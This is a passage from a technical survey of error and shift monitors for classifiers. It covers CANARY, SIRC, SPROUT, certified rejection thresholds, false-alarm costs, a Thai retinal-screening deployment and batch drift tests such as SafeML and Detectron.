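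Shin and Kim therefore built distance signals from combinations of three choices: which feature directions to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with the whole training set or only with its predicted class. On ViT-B/16, using only the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 points (a point is 0.01), compared with gains of 2.1 points from the choice of feature directions and 1.5 from the distance measure. When they combined the signals with MSP, the 5.6-point gain shrank to about 0.2 points, and the result was similar on the other networks.

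Training with cross-entropy loss should concentrate the information that separates classes in the directions that the final layer uses. An image that is far from its predicted class in those directions will usually have low confidence too, so the distance behaves like signal A. Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy. They conclude that the useful additional information is how unusual an image is for its predicted class in the other directions.

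Under distribution shift, it still matters whether the monitor uses distance to the predicted class or to the whole training set. On the natural adversarial photographs of ImageNet-A, adding the distance to the predicted class improved on MSP for every network. Adding the distance to the whole training set helped less, and it made the monitor worse on ViT-B/16.

### CANARY

Shin and Kim's monitor, CANARY, applies these findings. It needs full access to the classifier, the training data and a labelled validation set, but it doesn't require training a new network.

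1. **Residual.** Take the training images that the network classifies correctly, compute their mean feature vector μ, and find the 512 directions *V* in which their features vary most. Remove those directions from every feature vector, which leaves the residual r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ).
2. **Neighbour distance.** Store the training residuals separately for each class. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one in the predicted class.
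3. **Percentile scaling.** Let s_r be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance than the new image, and s_m the share with a lower MSP. Both run from 0 to 1, and a low value is suspicious.
4. **Weighted sum.** Combine the two percentiles into a score, where higher means safer:

score = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The developer picks the weight *w* that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images. The logarithm makes very low percentiles count heavily. Suppose one image has s_m = 0.60 and s_r = 0.02, and another has s_m = 0.40 and s_r = 0.50. With w = 0.8, the scores are −1.19 and −0.87, so the first image ranks as riskier although its confidence is higher. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −0.91, so the second image ranks as riskier.

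Across Shin and Kim's 385 combinations of network and shifted test set, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss of AUROC was 0.0002. The average gains were small, from 0.08 points on ViT-B/16 to 0.88 on EfficientNet-B4. CANARY rarely did worse than MSP partly because of the weight *w*. On ViT-B/16, *w* is 0.95, so the combined score is nearly the same as MSP and can't do much better or worse.

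A cautious weight also has a drawback. On renditions, CANARY reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, scoring lower than the single signal fDBD did on all five networks. On other test sets, however, fDBD scored as much as 6.6 points below MSP.

The residual may matter less than Shin and Kim suggest. They varied the number of directions removed from none to 90%, and CANARY's average AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five networks. They explain that the combination with MSP absorbs whatever is redundant. But the result also means that a neighbour distance on the complete features works almost as well. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that a signal is not redundant only if it leaves out the main directions. Removing these directions does save storage. For ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and the monitor adds some 50 microseconds per image.

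CANARY tends to help most where MSP is weakest on ordinary images. On two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in fine-tuning, CANARY gained 0.08 points where MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 and 0.42 points where MSP had 0.865. This is only a rough guide, because MSP was about equally good on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet (0.876) and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 (0.875), yet CANARY gained 0.1 points on the first and 0.4 on the second.

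Logit normalisation is a simpler remedy for weak confidence, and it reverses much of the damage from label smoothing. Cattelan and Silva (2024), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found that it fixed the poor confidence of many classifiers and that the improvement held under distribution shift. Shin and Kim did not include it among their 19 comparison signals, so it is unclear how much CANARY would add to a confidence signal repaired this way. Logit normalisation is worth trying first because it needs only the logits.

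CANARY's acknowledged weakness is confident errors on images that look typical of the wrong class. On ImageNet-A, its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.71, but it still improved on MSP by 0.2 to 1.6 points, so some errors there show up in the features.

### SIRC

Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) is an earlier method for a somewhat different task. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) wanted one signal that would reject both misclassified images and images of unknown classes. They observed that a signal can be better at OOD detection without being better for this purpose. With a ResNet-50, energy detected images of unknown classes better than MSP did, but it was no better at separating them from correctly classified images. Its advantage came from scoring misclassified images of known classes more like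 correctly classified ones, which makes a monitor worse.

SIRC relies on MSP unless a second score *s* is unusually low. This score should be lower for unfamiliar images, and it need not distinguish errors from correct predictions. Xia and Bouganis used either the length of the feature vector or the negative of the residual from ViM. If *s* has mean μ and standard deviation σ on familiar data, the signal, with its sign changed so that higher means riskier, is

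risk = (1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/σ − 3))

For an image with an average *s*, the second factor is 1.05. It rises to 2 when *s* is three standard deviations below the mean and to 21 when it is six below. An image with an MSP of 0.98 and an *s* six standard deviations below the mean therefore has a risk of 0.42, compared with 0.105 for an image with an MSP of 0.90 and an average *s*. However, if the softmax has rounded MSP to exactly 1, the risk is zero whatever the value of *s*.

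Simpler rules disturb the ranking of familiar images. In a weighted sum such as MSP + c × s, random variation in *s* shifts every image's score, even for images where *s* is uninformative. A product such as MSP × s also depends on the arbitrary zero point of *s*. If two images have MSPs of 0.99 and 0.95 and *s* values of 100 and 110, the second has the higher product, but adding 1,000 to both *s* values reverses the order.

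An experiment by Shin and Kim shows how much the combination rule matters. They combined MSP with the error in rebuilding an image's features from their main directions, using two rules. Multiplying MSP by a percentile of this error lowered AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 points. With CANARY's weighted sum, the change in AUROC ranged from −2.7 to +0.3 points.

They also compared SIRC with CANARY. The table gives the average AUROC gain over MSP, in points, on the 77 shifted test sets. SIRC uses the ViM residual in this comparison.

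| Network | AUROC of MSP, ordinary images | Weight on MSP in CANARY | Gain, SIRC | Gain, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | −0.66 | +0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | +0.02 | +0.45 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | +0.18 | +0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | −0.01 | +0.88 |

SIRC did worse than MSP in 170 of the 385 combinations, by up to 3.9 points. But all these images belong to known classes, so the comparison doesn't test SIRC on the unknown classes that Xia and Bouganis designed it for. Shin and Kim did not test CANARY on unknown classes either. *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) presents a later version of SIRC that combines several second scores, because each one helps with only some unfamiliar datasets.

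### SPROUT and its checker classifiers

Unlike CANARY and SIRC, which need a network's features, SPROUT needs only black-box access to a classifier that returns class probabilities, along with training data to set up its measures. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli introduced SPROUT in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023). Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues tested it more widely in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (2026).

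SPROUT computes up to nine measures for each prediction and passes them to a second classifier, the combiner, which accepts or rejects the prediction. Several measures use checkers, additional classifiers trained for the same task. Each of these measures is positive if the checker agrees with the main classifier and negative if it disagrees, and the measure's size is meant to reflect how certain the checker is. The importance scores in the table show how much the combiner relied on each measure and add up to about 1 in each column.

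| Measure | What it computes | Importance, tables | Importance, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence range | Share of columns with values outside their usual range | 0.03 | not used |
| 1 − MSP | Lack of confidence in the predicted class | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Entropy | Spread of the class probabilities | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Naive Bayes | Entropy of a simple classifier that treats columns as independent | 0.01 | not used |
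| One checker | Agreement with one other classifier | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Several checkers | Average agreement with a group of classifiers | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Bagged checkers | Agreement with decision trees trained on different samples | 0.29 | not used |
| Neighbour agreement | Share of the 19 nearest training rows that the classifier puts in the same class | 0.004 | not used |
| Rebuilding error | Error of an autoencoder on the input | 0.02 | 0.09 |

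Checkers account for 87% of the importance on tables and 59% on images. Neighbour agreement has very little importance on tables, although it is among the slowest measures to compute. These scores don't show how much worse the monitor would be without a given measure, because importance is split between measures that overlap, such as MSP and entropy. The scores for tables are also identical to those Zoppi and colleagues published in 2023, although the classifiers and datasets used to train the combiner have changed, so these scores may describe the older version.

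Khokhar and colleagues used 31 tabular datasets and four image datasets. The tabular datasets cover network attacks, attempts to deceive biometric sensors, hardware failures and connected devices. To train the combiner for tabular data, a random forest, they ran nine classifiers on 26 of the tabular datasets and recorded the measures for more than 13 million predictions, along with whether each prediction was wrong. They then applied the combiner to the other five without retraining it, although the checkers and other measures still needed training data from each new dataset.

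The results on tabular data range from almost perfect to mediocre. On the network dataset SDN20, logistic regression got 22.63% of its predictions wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the predictions, including all the errors, so it lost almost no correct ones. On UNSW, another network dataset, Zoppi and colleagues found that SPROUT halved a decision tree's errors, from 14.8% of all predictions to 7.4%. It also rejected correct predictions, which made up 5% of all predictions, so only 60% of its rejections were errors.

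Results on images varied just as much. SPROUT cut the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from 16.7% to 3.3% on photographs of food. It caught almost every error on CIFAR-10 while rejecting few predictions, but removed only a small share of the errors on flowers and facial expressions. SPROUT was also less effective with anomaly detectors trained without labels.

The checkers may contribute more to the best results than the combination of measures does. For tables, the checkers include boosted trees, which are usually more accurate than logistic regression. For AlexNet, they include five other networks, most of them newer. If a checker is nearly always right, rejecting every disagreement removes nearly every error, but the developer could then use the checker as the classifier. SPROUT also takes about four times as long as the classifier alone on tables and five times as long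 on images. Khokhar and colleagues compare SPROUT only with having no monitor, so their results don't show whether it catches more errors than MSP at the same rejection rate.

### Whether a learned combiner transfers

SPROUT's combiner worked on several datasets that were absent from its training data, which is encouraging. However, the training and test data were not always fully separate. In one of the test splits that Khokhar and colleagues describe, the held-out datasets include hard-drive records from 2020, while the training datasets include a table of the same company's records from 2017 to 2020. That table has almost exactly as many rows as the four yearly tables together, so it probably contains the held-out 2020 records. This does not affect the results for SDN20 and UNSW.

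Khokhar and colleagues also did not test how the combiner handles distribution shift, which a new dataset does not by itself create. They split each dataset into a training and a test part, so the checkers were set up on data much like the data they later judged. If a deployed classifier meets a new kind of input, checkers with the same gap in their training data may all make the same mistake. A combiner that has learned to accept predictions when the checkers agree would then accept the error.

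Other monitors fitted to labelled data, such as ViLU for images and HUQ for text, helped less under some shifts. CANARY avoided large losses by learning only one number, the weight on MSP, from ordinary images. A combiner with many parameters can learn more complex relations between signals, but some of those relations may hold only for the data it was trained on. A developer can test for this by training the combiner without one whole type of shift, such as every image from one camera, then comparing it with MSP on that type at the same coverage.

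## Choosing a threshold and handling rejected predictions

A signal only ranks predictions, so developers must also choose the value at which the monitor starts rejecting them. Copying this threshold from another system is risky, because the same value can reject very different shares of predictions from different classifiers. When Khokhar and colleagues rejected every prediction with an MSP below 0.8, they rejected almost none from some classifiers but 62% from a logistic regression on network traffic. Developers therefore set the threshold using calibration examples, which are labelled examples from the intended task that were not used to develop the classifier or the signal.

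### Certifying one threshold

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance, and the monitor accepts *m* calibration examples, all correctly classified. If the true error rate among accepted predictions were *r*, the chance of *m* correct predictions in a row would be (1 − r)ᵐ. Let δ be the risk of a wrong certificate that the developer will tolerate. Setting the chance equal to δ and solving for *r* gives an upper bound on the error rate:

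U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

With δ = 0.05, 58 accepted examples without an error give a bound of 5.03%, and 59 give 4.95%. Certifying a 5% limit at 95% confidence therefore takes 59 such examples, and a 1% limit takes 299.

If some accepted examples are wrong, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer is exactly δ. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then takes 93 accepted examples with one error, or 124 with two.

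The 95% refers to the draw of calibration examples. If many developers each drew their own set, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true error rate. The certificate covers the selective risk over all future accepted predictions, not the risk of any particular one. Some methods give a weaker guarantee. The threshold rule in *LEC* (2025) keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over calibration sets, so with a 5% limit, half of all deployments could have an error rate of 4% and the other half 6%.

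### Certifying the best of several thresholds

Developers usually try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most predictions. The more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds all had true error rates just above 5% and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at δ/20 = 0.0025, which takes 117 error-free examples instead of 59. The correction is valid even when the thresholds accept many of the same examples. As an alternative, *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes choosing the threshold on one set of labelled examples and certifying it on another. The second set then tests only one threshold, so the full δ applies, but the developer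 has to split the labelled examples between the two steps.

Geifman and El-Yaniv extended certified thresholds to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Learn then Test* (2021) treats choosing a threshold as a series of statistical tests, one per candidate threshold. Its ImageNet experiment uses 5,000 calibration images and a grid of 1,001 thresholds.

Many developers skip the bound and take the loosest threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often this fails. With 200 simulated calibration examples and a 5% limit, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. Certified thresholds kept the true error rate within the limit in every trial, but they often rejected every prediction.

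The number of labelled examples needed also depends on the bound. In Zhou and Wang's setting, with 200 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.1, certifying a 10% limit takes 73 error-free examples with the Clopper–Pearson bound and 380 with the looser Hoeffding bound. A developer with 200 labels could not certify that limit with Hoeffding, even for a perfect classifier.

### A small worked case

*ShiftGuard* (November 2026) applies this procedure to one ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It compares five signals, each with 21 thresholds and three calibration set sizes, for a total of 315 rules. Certifying an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence across all 315 rules, requires at least 171 accepted examples with no errors. The distance signal measures how far an image's features are from the average for the predicted class, and logistic regression combines the signals. The table shows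 the share of 10,000 test images accepted using each signal under a certified 5% error limit.

| Signal | AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | not certified | not certified | 62.0% |
| All three | 0.881 | not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

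Adding distance made the monitor worse. The combination of all three signals needed 1,000 labelled images to reach the coverage that entropy reached with 500. With 250 labelled images, a threshold was allowed to accept hardly any errors. The entropy threshold accepted 178 of the 250 images with no errors, but distance ranks more errors among the safest predictions. The most trusted half of the test images contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy, 34 when ranked by the combination and 48 when ranked by distance.

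The certificates are conservative. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846 predictions, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong. The bound on the error rate is 4.03% because it has to hold for 315 rules at once. For a single rule fixed in advance, it would be about 2.7%. On the test images, 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

These results come from one network, one training run and one dataset of clean images. The distance signal is also simple and ignores correlations between features. *ShiftGuard* suggests that most MSP values cluster near 1, so random variation in distance reorders them, but it did not test this explanation. CANARY, by contrast, gained slightly from distance on larger networks. The safer lesson from *ShiftGuard* is that a signal that ranks errors badly also needs more labels to certify.

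### Why the guarantee lapses under shift

The formula (1 − r)ᵐ assumes that calibration examples and future inputs come from the same population. After a distribution shift, the inputs come from a different population, so the bound does not apply to the new error rate.

The next table shows what could happen to *ShiftGuard*'s entropy threshold. The first row contains its measured results, and the others are hypothetical.

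| Situation | Errors in 10,000 predictions | Share of errors rejected | Share of correct predictions rejected | Predictions accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 708 | 75% | 11% | 8,482 | 2.1% |
| Harder images | 2,000 | 75% | 11% | 7,644 | 6.4% |
| Harder images, more confident errors | 2,000 | 50% | 11% | 8,153 | 12.3% |
| New camera that lowers confidence | 708 | 95% | 60% | 3,752 | 0.9% |

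In the second row, the monitor separates errors from correct predictions as well as before, but the 5% limit still fails because there are more errors to let through. This matters for corrupted images, where the AUROC of MSP falls only slightly while accuracy falls a lot. The ranking can also get worse, as Rabanser and Papernot found when confidence moved further from a perfect ranking with more severe image corruption. In the last row, the limit holds, but the monitor rejects four times as many predictions as before.

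Zhou and Wang isolated the effect of shift by splitting the same simulated data in two ways. Certified thresholds exceeded their limits in at most 1% of trials when the calibration and test data contained the same groups, and in 9% to 30% when the test groups were new. The tolerance was 10%.

They found the same pattern in a detector of AI-generated images, where the outcome depended on which generators were missing from calibration. Under a 20% limit, the threshold never failed when at most one of the three hardest generators was missing, but always failed when all three were.

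Under shift, a certified threshold may still exceed its limit less often than an uncertified one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested language models on decisions under shift with a 10% limit. An uncertified conformal threshold exceeded the limit in 9 of 27 tests, and a certified threshold on a different signal exceeded it in 3. The certified threshold also accepted fewer inputs, 56% compared with 74%.

There are three ways to restore some protection, and each has a cost:

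- **Stricter thresholds.** Zhou and Wang certified a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. With a 10% limit, failures fell from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.
- **Reweighting.** Under covariate shift, a developer can give more weight to calibration examples of a kind that has become more common. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, also require a minimum coverage, because a monitor can satisfy an error limit by rejecting nearly everything. Across 1,024 simulated settings, their method issued a certificate in 583 when it knew the exact weights but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was wrong. For a system calibrated on Wikipedia questions and then used on news articles, it refused to certify any threshold.
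- **New labels.** *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) has people label a random sample of recent inputs, and computes a bound that stays valid however often the operator checks it. This also works under concept shift, which reweighting cannot correct, as long as labels arrive quickly enough.

An operator who only wants to control the number of rejections needs no labels, but shift also affects that number. Khokhar and colleagues set a threshold to reject 15% of validation predictions. On three test sets that included unknown kinds of attack or fault, the same threshold rejected 11% to 21% of a logistic regression's predictions.

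### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor rejects 90% of errors and 5% of correct predictions. The share of its rejections that are errors depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

| Classifier's error rate | Errors rejected, per 10,000 predictions | Correct predictions rejected | Share of rejections that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
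| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. Making a classifier more accurate therefore lowers the share of its monitor's alarms that are correct, unless the false alarm rate also falls. In *ShiftGuard*, where the classifier was wrong 7% of the time, the entropy monitor rejected 1,518 test images, of which 534 (35%) were misclassified. This share also varies greatly with the data. Khokhar and colleagues measured 41% for one monitor on network attacks and 99% for another on failures in a train's air system.

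Even a low false alarm rate can cause many interruptions when a classifier makes frequent decisions. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers an industrial plant with one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false alarm rate of 1% then produces about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% produces about three. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) reports that clinicians respond more slowly to real events when most alerts are false, and cites studies in which 74% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors required no action.

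Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on how much an error costs. At a 1% error rate, the monitor in the table rejects 585 predictions to catch 90 errors, or 6.5 per error. If each rejection leads to one review and the reviewer corrects every error, the monitor is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 6.5 reviews. At a 0.1% error rate, an error would have to cost more than 56 reviews.

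Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derived a similar break-even point for monitors that stop a robot and restart its task. If *p* is the share of attempts that fail and *d* is the share of failures the monitor catches, it is

highest affordable false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × d × saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm

In their simulations, even a perfect detector that caught every failure immediately was worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, did worse than having no monitor. These limits are low partly because the simulations assume that a failure only wastes the time left in the attempt. If a failure could cause damage, many more false alarms would be justified.

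### What follows a rejection

**Human review.** The reviewers' workload is the number of rejections multiplied by the time each one takes. At two minutes per image, *ShiftGuard*'s 1,518 rejections would take about 51 hours. With the hypothetical new camera, the rejections from the same 10,000 images would take 208 hours. If the reviewers can't keep up, the system has to delay its answers or loosen the threshold just when the classifier is receiving unfamiliar data.

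A second, larger model can classify the rejected inputs. If it needs 20 times as much compute per input as the first model and receives 15% of the inputs, the average compute per input is 4 times that of the first model, compared with 20 times if the larger model handled every input. But the rejected inputs are the hard ones. If the second model classified 80% of *ShiftGuard*'s rejected images correctly, it would add 304 errors to the 174 already accepted. The combined error rate would be 4.8%, better than the original 7.1% but far above the 2.1% among accepted predictions. A certificate for the first model's threshold does not cover the second model's predictions.

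Some systems can switch to a safe default when a prediction is rejected. Khokhar and colleagues give examples from transport. A car that receives no prediction from its pedestrian detector can brake. Railway systems already treat a component that produces no output for several cycles as faulty and move to a safe state. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so its other systems have to work without the prediction.

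Frequent rejections are also a problem when they trigger a default action, such as braking. A car that classifies ten frames per second and rejects 0.1% of them would brake every 100 seconds on average. Requiring several rejections in a row prevents most of this braking but delays the response. It also helps less than it would if errors were independent, because consecutive frames look alike.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

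Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that detects the condition in photographs of the eye. Over eight months, they visited 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed a specialist any images that looked normal and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer. The system could in principle answer within ten minutes.

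Google's AI for eye screening refused to grade images below a quality threshold. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs, but nurses often worked in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour. According to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

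The threshold kept the system from guessing, but the clinics had no easy way to handle the images it rejected. The same article reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of the patients each year. If a fifth of those screened needed a specialist because of a rejected image, each specialist would have 2,700 extra cases a year, or about 11 per working day.

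During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's records, instead of the clinic referring the patient automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary journeys without loosening the threshold.

Many of the rejections may have been justified. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, human readers called between 3% and 27% of retinal images ungradable. The paper also cites a finding that half of patients with such images have significant eye disease, so a system that treated ungradable images as healthy would miss these cases.

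*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the technology, covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. The system detected 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, while the specialists detected 84.8%. Human review is therefore not always more accurate than the prediction it replaces.

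### Whether rejections fall unevenly on some groups

In retinal screening, rejections are unlikely to be spread evenly across patients. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* notes that cataracts often make images ungradable and are common in poorer countries. Patients with a dense cataract need an eye examination anyway, so rejecting their images may help them. But a rejection caused by a dark room burdens patients because of where they live. The overall rejection rate counts both kinds of rejection equally.

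Training data can also cause uneven rejection. Wu and colleagues found that tabular foundation models' predictions had much lower confidence for new entities than for familiar ones. A fixed threshold could therefore reject the predictions for most patients from a newly added hospital, even when those predictions are right.

A monitor can also accept too many errors for one group while the overall error rate stays within the limit. If it accepts 8,000 predictions for one group with 1% errors and 482 for another with 20% errors, the overall error rate is 2.1%, which meets a 5% limit. Zhou and Wang found gaps of this size between image generators. Under one threshold, the share of fakes among accepted images ranged from 0–2% for the easiest generators to 23–30% for the hardest. Their groups were generators and machine types, so the gap may be a different size for groups of people, such as patients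 or loan applicants.

Rejecting more inputs does not necessarily help the worst-off classes. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested image–text models on sketches and rejected sketches whose conformal set contained too many classes. For the 47% to 74% of sketches that remained, the sets contained the correct class almost as often as intended on average, but still much less often for the worst-off classes.

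A developer can certify each group separately if there are enough labels. With ten groups and one fixed threshold each, certifying an error rate of at most 5% for all of them at 95% confidence takes at least 104 accepted examples per group, all classified correctly, or 1,040 in total. Harder groups will then need stricter thresholds and will have more of their predictions rejected. Whether that is fair depends on what happens after a rejection. A patient may be better off with a prompt review by a specialist than with an automatic answer, but may never get an answer if the referral is to a distant clinic.

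## Alarms over batches of inputs

A batch of inputs can reveal a change that is too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose a classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) averages 0.90 in testing, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and dirt on the camera lowers the average to 0.87. For a single image, that drop is a fifth of a standard deviation. The average over 128 images has a standard deviation of only 0.15/√128 ≈ 0.013, so the same drop is more than two standard deviations. Over 1,000 images it is more than six.

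The proportions of different kinds of input can also change. If cyclists rise from 5% to 15% of road users, each cyclist may still look ordinary. The growing share of patients with sepsis alerts in American hospitals was a change of this kind.

A batch alarm gives the operator a reason to check the classifier, retrain it or take it out of use, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

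### SafeML

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, propose comparing the distribution of each input feature with its distribution in the training data, separately for each class:

1. During training, store the distribution of every feature within each class.
2. In use, collect new inputs in a buffer and group them by predicted class, since the true classes are unknown.
3. For each group and feature, measure the distance between the new distribution and the stored one.
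4. If the distance is small, trust the classifier. If it is large, switch to a fallback or ask a person to take over.

One of the distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If F(x) is the share of values at or below x, it is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_train(x)|

If 10% of the signs that a classifier labels "stop" are really something else, they can move the underlying distribution a distance of at most 0.10, however strange they are, because the other 90% still follow the old distribution. In batches of 128, chance alone produces a distance above 0.12 about 5% of the time, so an alarm set at that threshold can easily miss these signs. In batches of 1,000, the threshold for the same false alarm rate falls to 0.043.

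Comparing one feature at a time also misses changes in how features relate to each other. If older applicants used to earn more than younger ones and now earn less, the distributions of age and income can both stay the same. Aslansefat and colleagues tested their distance measures on a dataset in which the two classes have the same mean and variance on each feature. Two of the measures greatly overestimated the accuracy of a linear classifier.

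The SafeML project's documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) choose the buffer size by power analysis, which calculates how many inputs a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For example, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two means, with 80% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, takes about 64 inputs in each sample. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 390.

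Farhad and colleagues base the threshold on the distance between the training data and the test examples that the classifier gets wrong. In a driving simulator, these examples lay further from the training data than correctly classified ones. But a threshold based only on errors may be too high for a real batch, in which errors are a minority. Their traffic-sign network was also so accurate (99.73%) that it made too few errors for the test. They therefore treated one class as unknown, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. Most of the errors were then signs of a class the network had never learned, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary confusions between known signs.

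### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. There are three common versions:

- Black-box shift detection applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the classifier's probability for each class. With ten classes it runs ten tests, so the Bonferroni correction lowers each test's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%.
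- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a measure of similarity between pairs of inputs. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples.
- A domain classifier learns to tell new inputs from training inputs. If it is right only half the time on inputs held back from its training, it has found no difference.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, cite earlier work in which black-box shift detection, using about 200 inputs, identified several artificial changes to images. They also note that a test on outputs cannot detect every shift, because different input distributions can produce the same outputs.

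These tests detect changes in the data, not losses of accuracy, and the difference matters more with large batches. With 100,000 inputs, the threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic at a 5% false alarm rate falls to 0.004, so a trivial change in one feature can set off the alarm. An operator with that much data should also set a minimum size of change for an alarm.

### Estimating accuracy from average confidence

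If a classifier is calibrated on the new data, its average MSP estimates its accuracy, but it may not stay calibrated after a shift. For the Telegram classifier that ran unchanged from January to May, this method would have estimated that the error rate rose by 3 percentage points, when it actually rose by 21.

Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead of the average, chosen so that the share of labelled validation predictions above it equals the accuracy on those predictions. They then estimate accuracy on new inputs as the share of new predictions above the same threshold. For example, if validation accuracy is 92% and 92% of validation predictions have an MSP above 0.65, the threshold is 0.65. If only 85% of new predictions exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. This corrects for overconfidence already present in validation, but not for new overconfidence caused by the shift.

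### Training a model to disagree

Detectron, a test by Ginsberg and colleagues, trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one on the new batch while still matching the training labels, whereas an ensemble's members disagree by chance. If the new classifiers succeed, the training data did not determine the right answers for that batch.

For a new input that the deployed classifier puts in class *f*, the disagreement loss with N classes is

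−(1/(N − 1)) Σ_{c≠f} log g_c(x)

where g_c(x) is the new classifier's probability for class *c*. With three classes, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a loss of 2.30 if the deployed classifier chose the first class. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 give 0.80. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the training data plus a small weight times this loss on the batch. With *m* new inputs, the weight is 1/(m + 1), so contradicting the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.

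Detectron trains several such classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the monitored classifier. The signal is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with it. Detectron repeats the procedure on held-out familiar data and raises an alarm if the new batch produces significantly more disagreement. The method also works with boosted trees. Ginsberg and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier tests, particularly with as few as ten new inputs. The figure of 200 for black-box shift detection comes from different experiments, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

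The drawback is that every check requires the training data and new rounds of training. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids both:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over the logits instead of fixed values.
2. For a batch, draw many sets of logits, and draw a class for each input from the resulting probabilities.
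3. Calculate how often each set of classes differs from the classifier's normal predictions, and keep the highest rate.
4. Repeat this on many familiar batches before deployment. Raise an alarm if a new batch's highest rate is above, say, 95% of the familiar ones.

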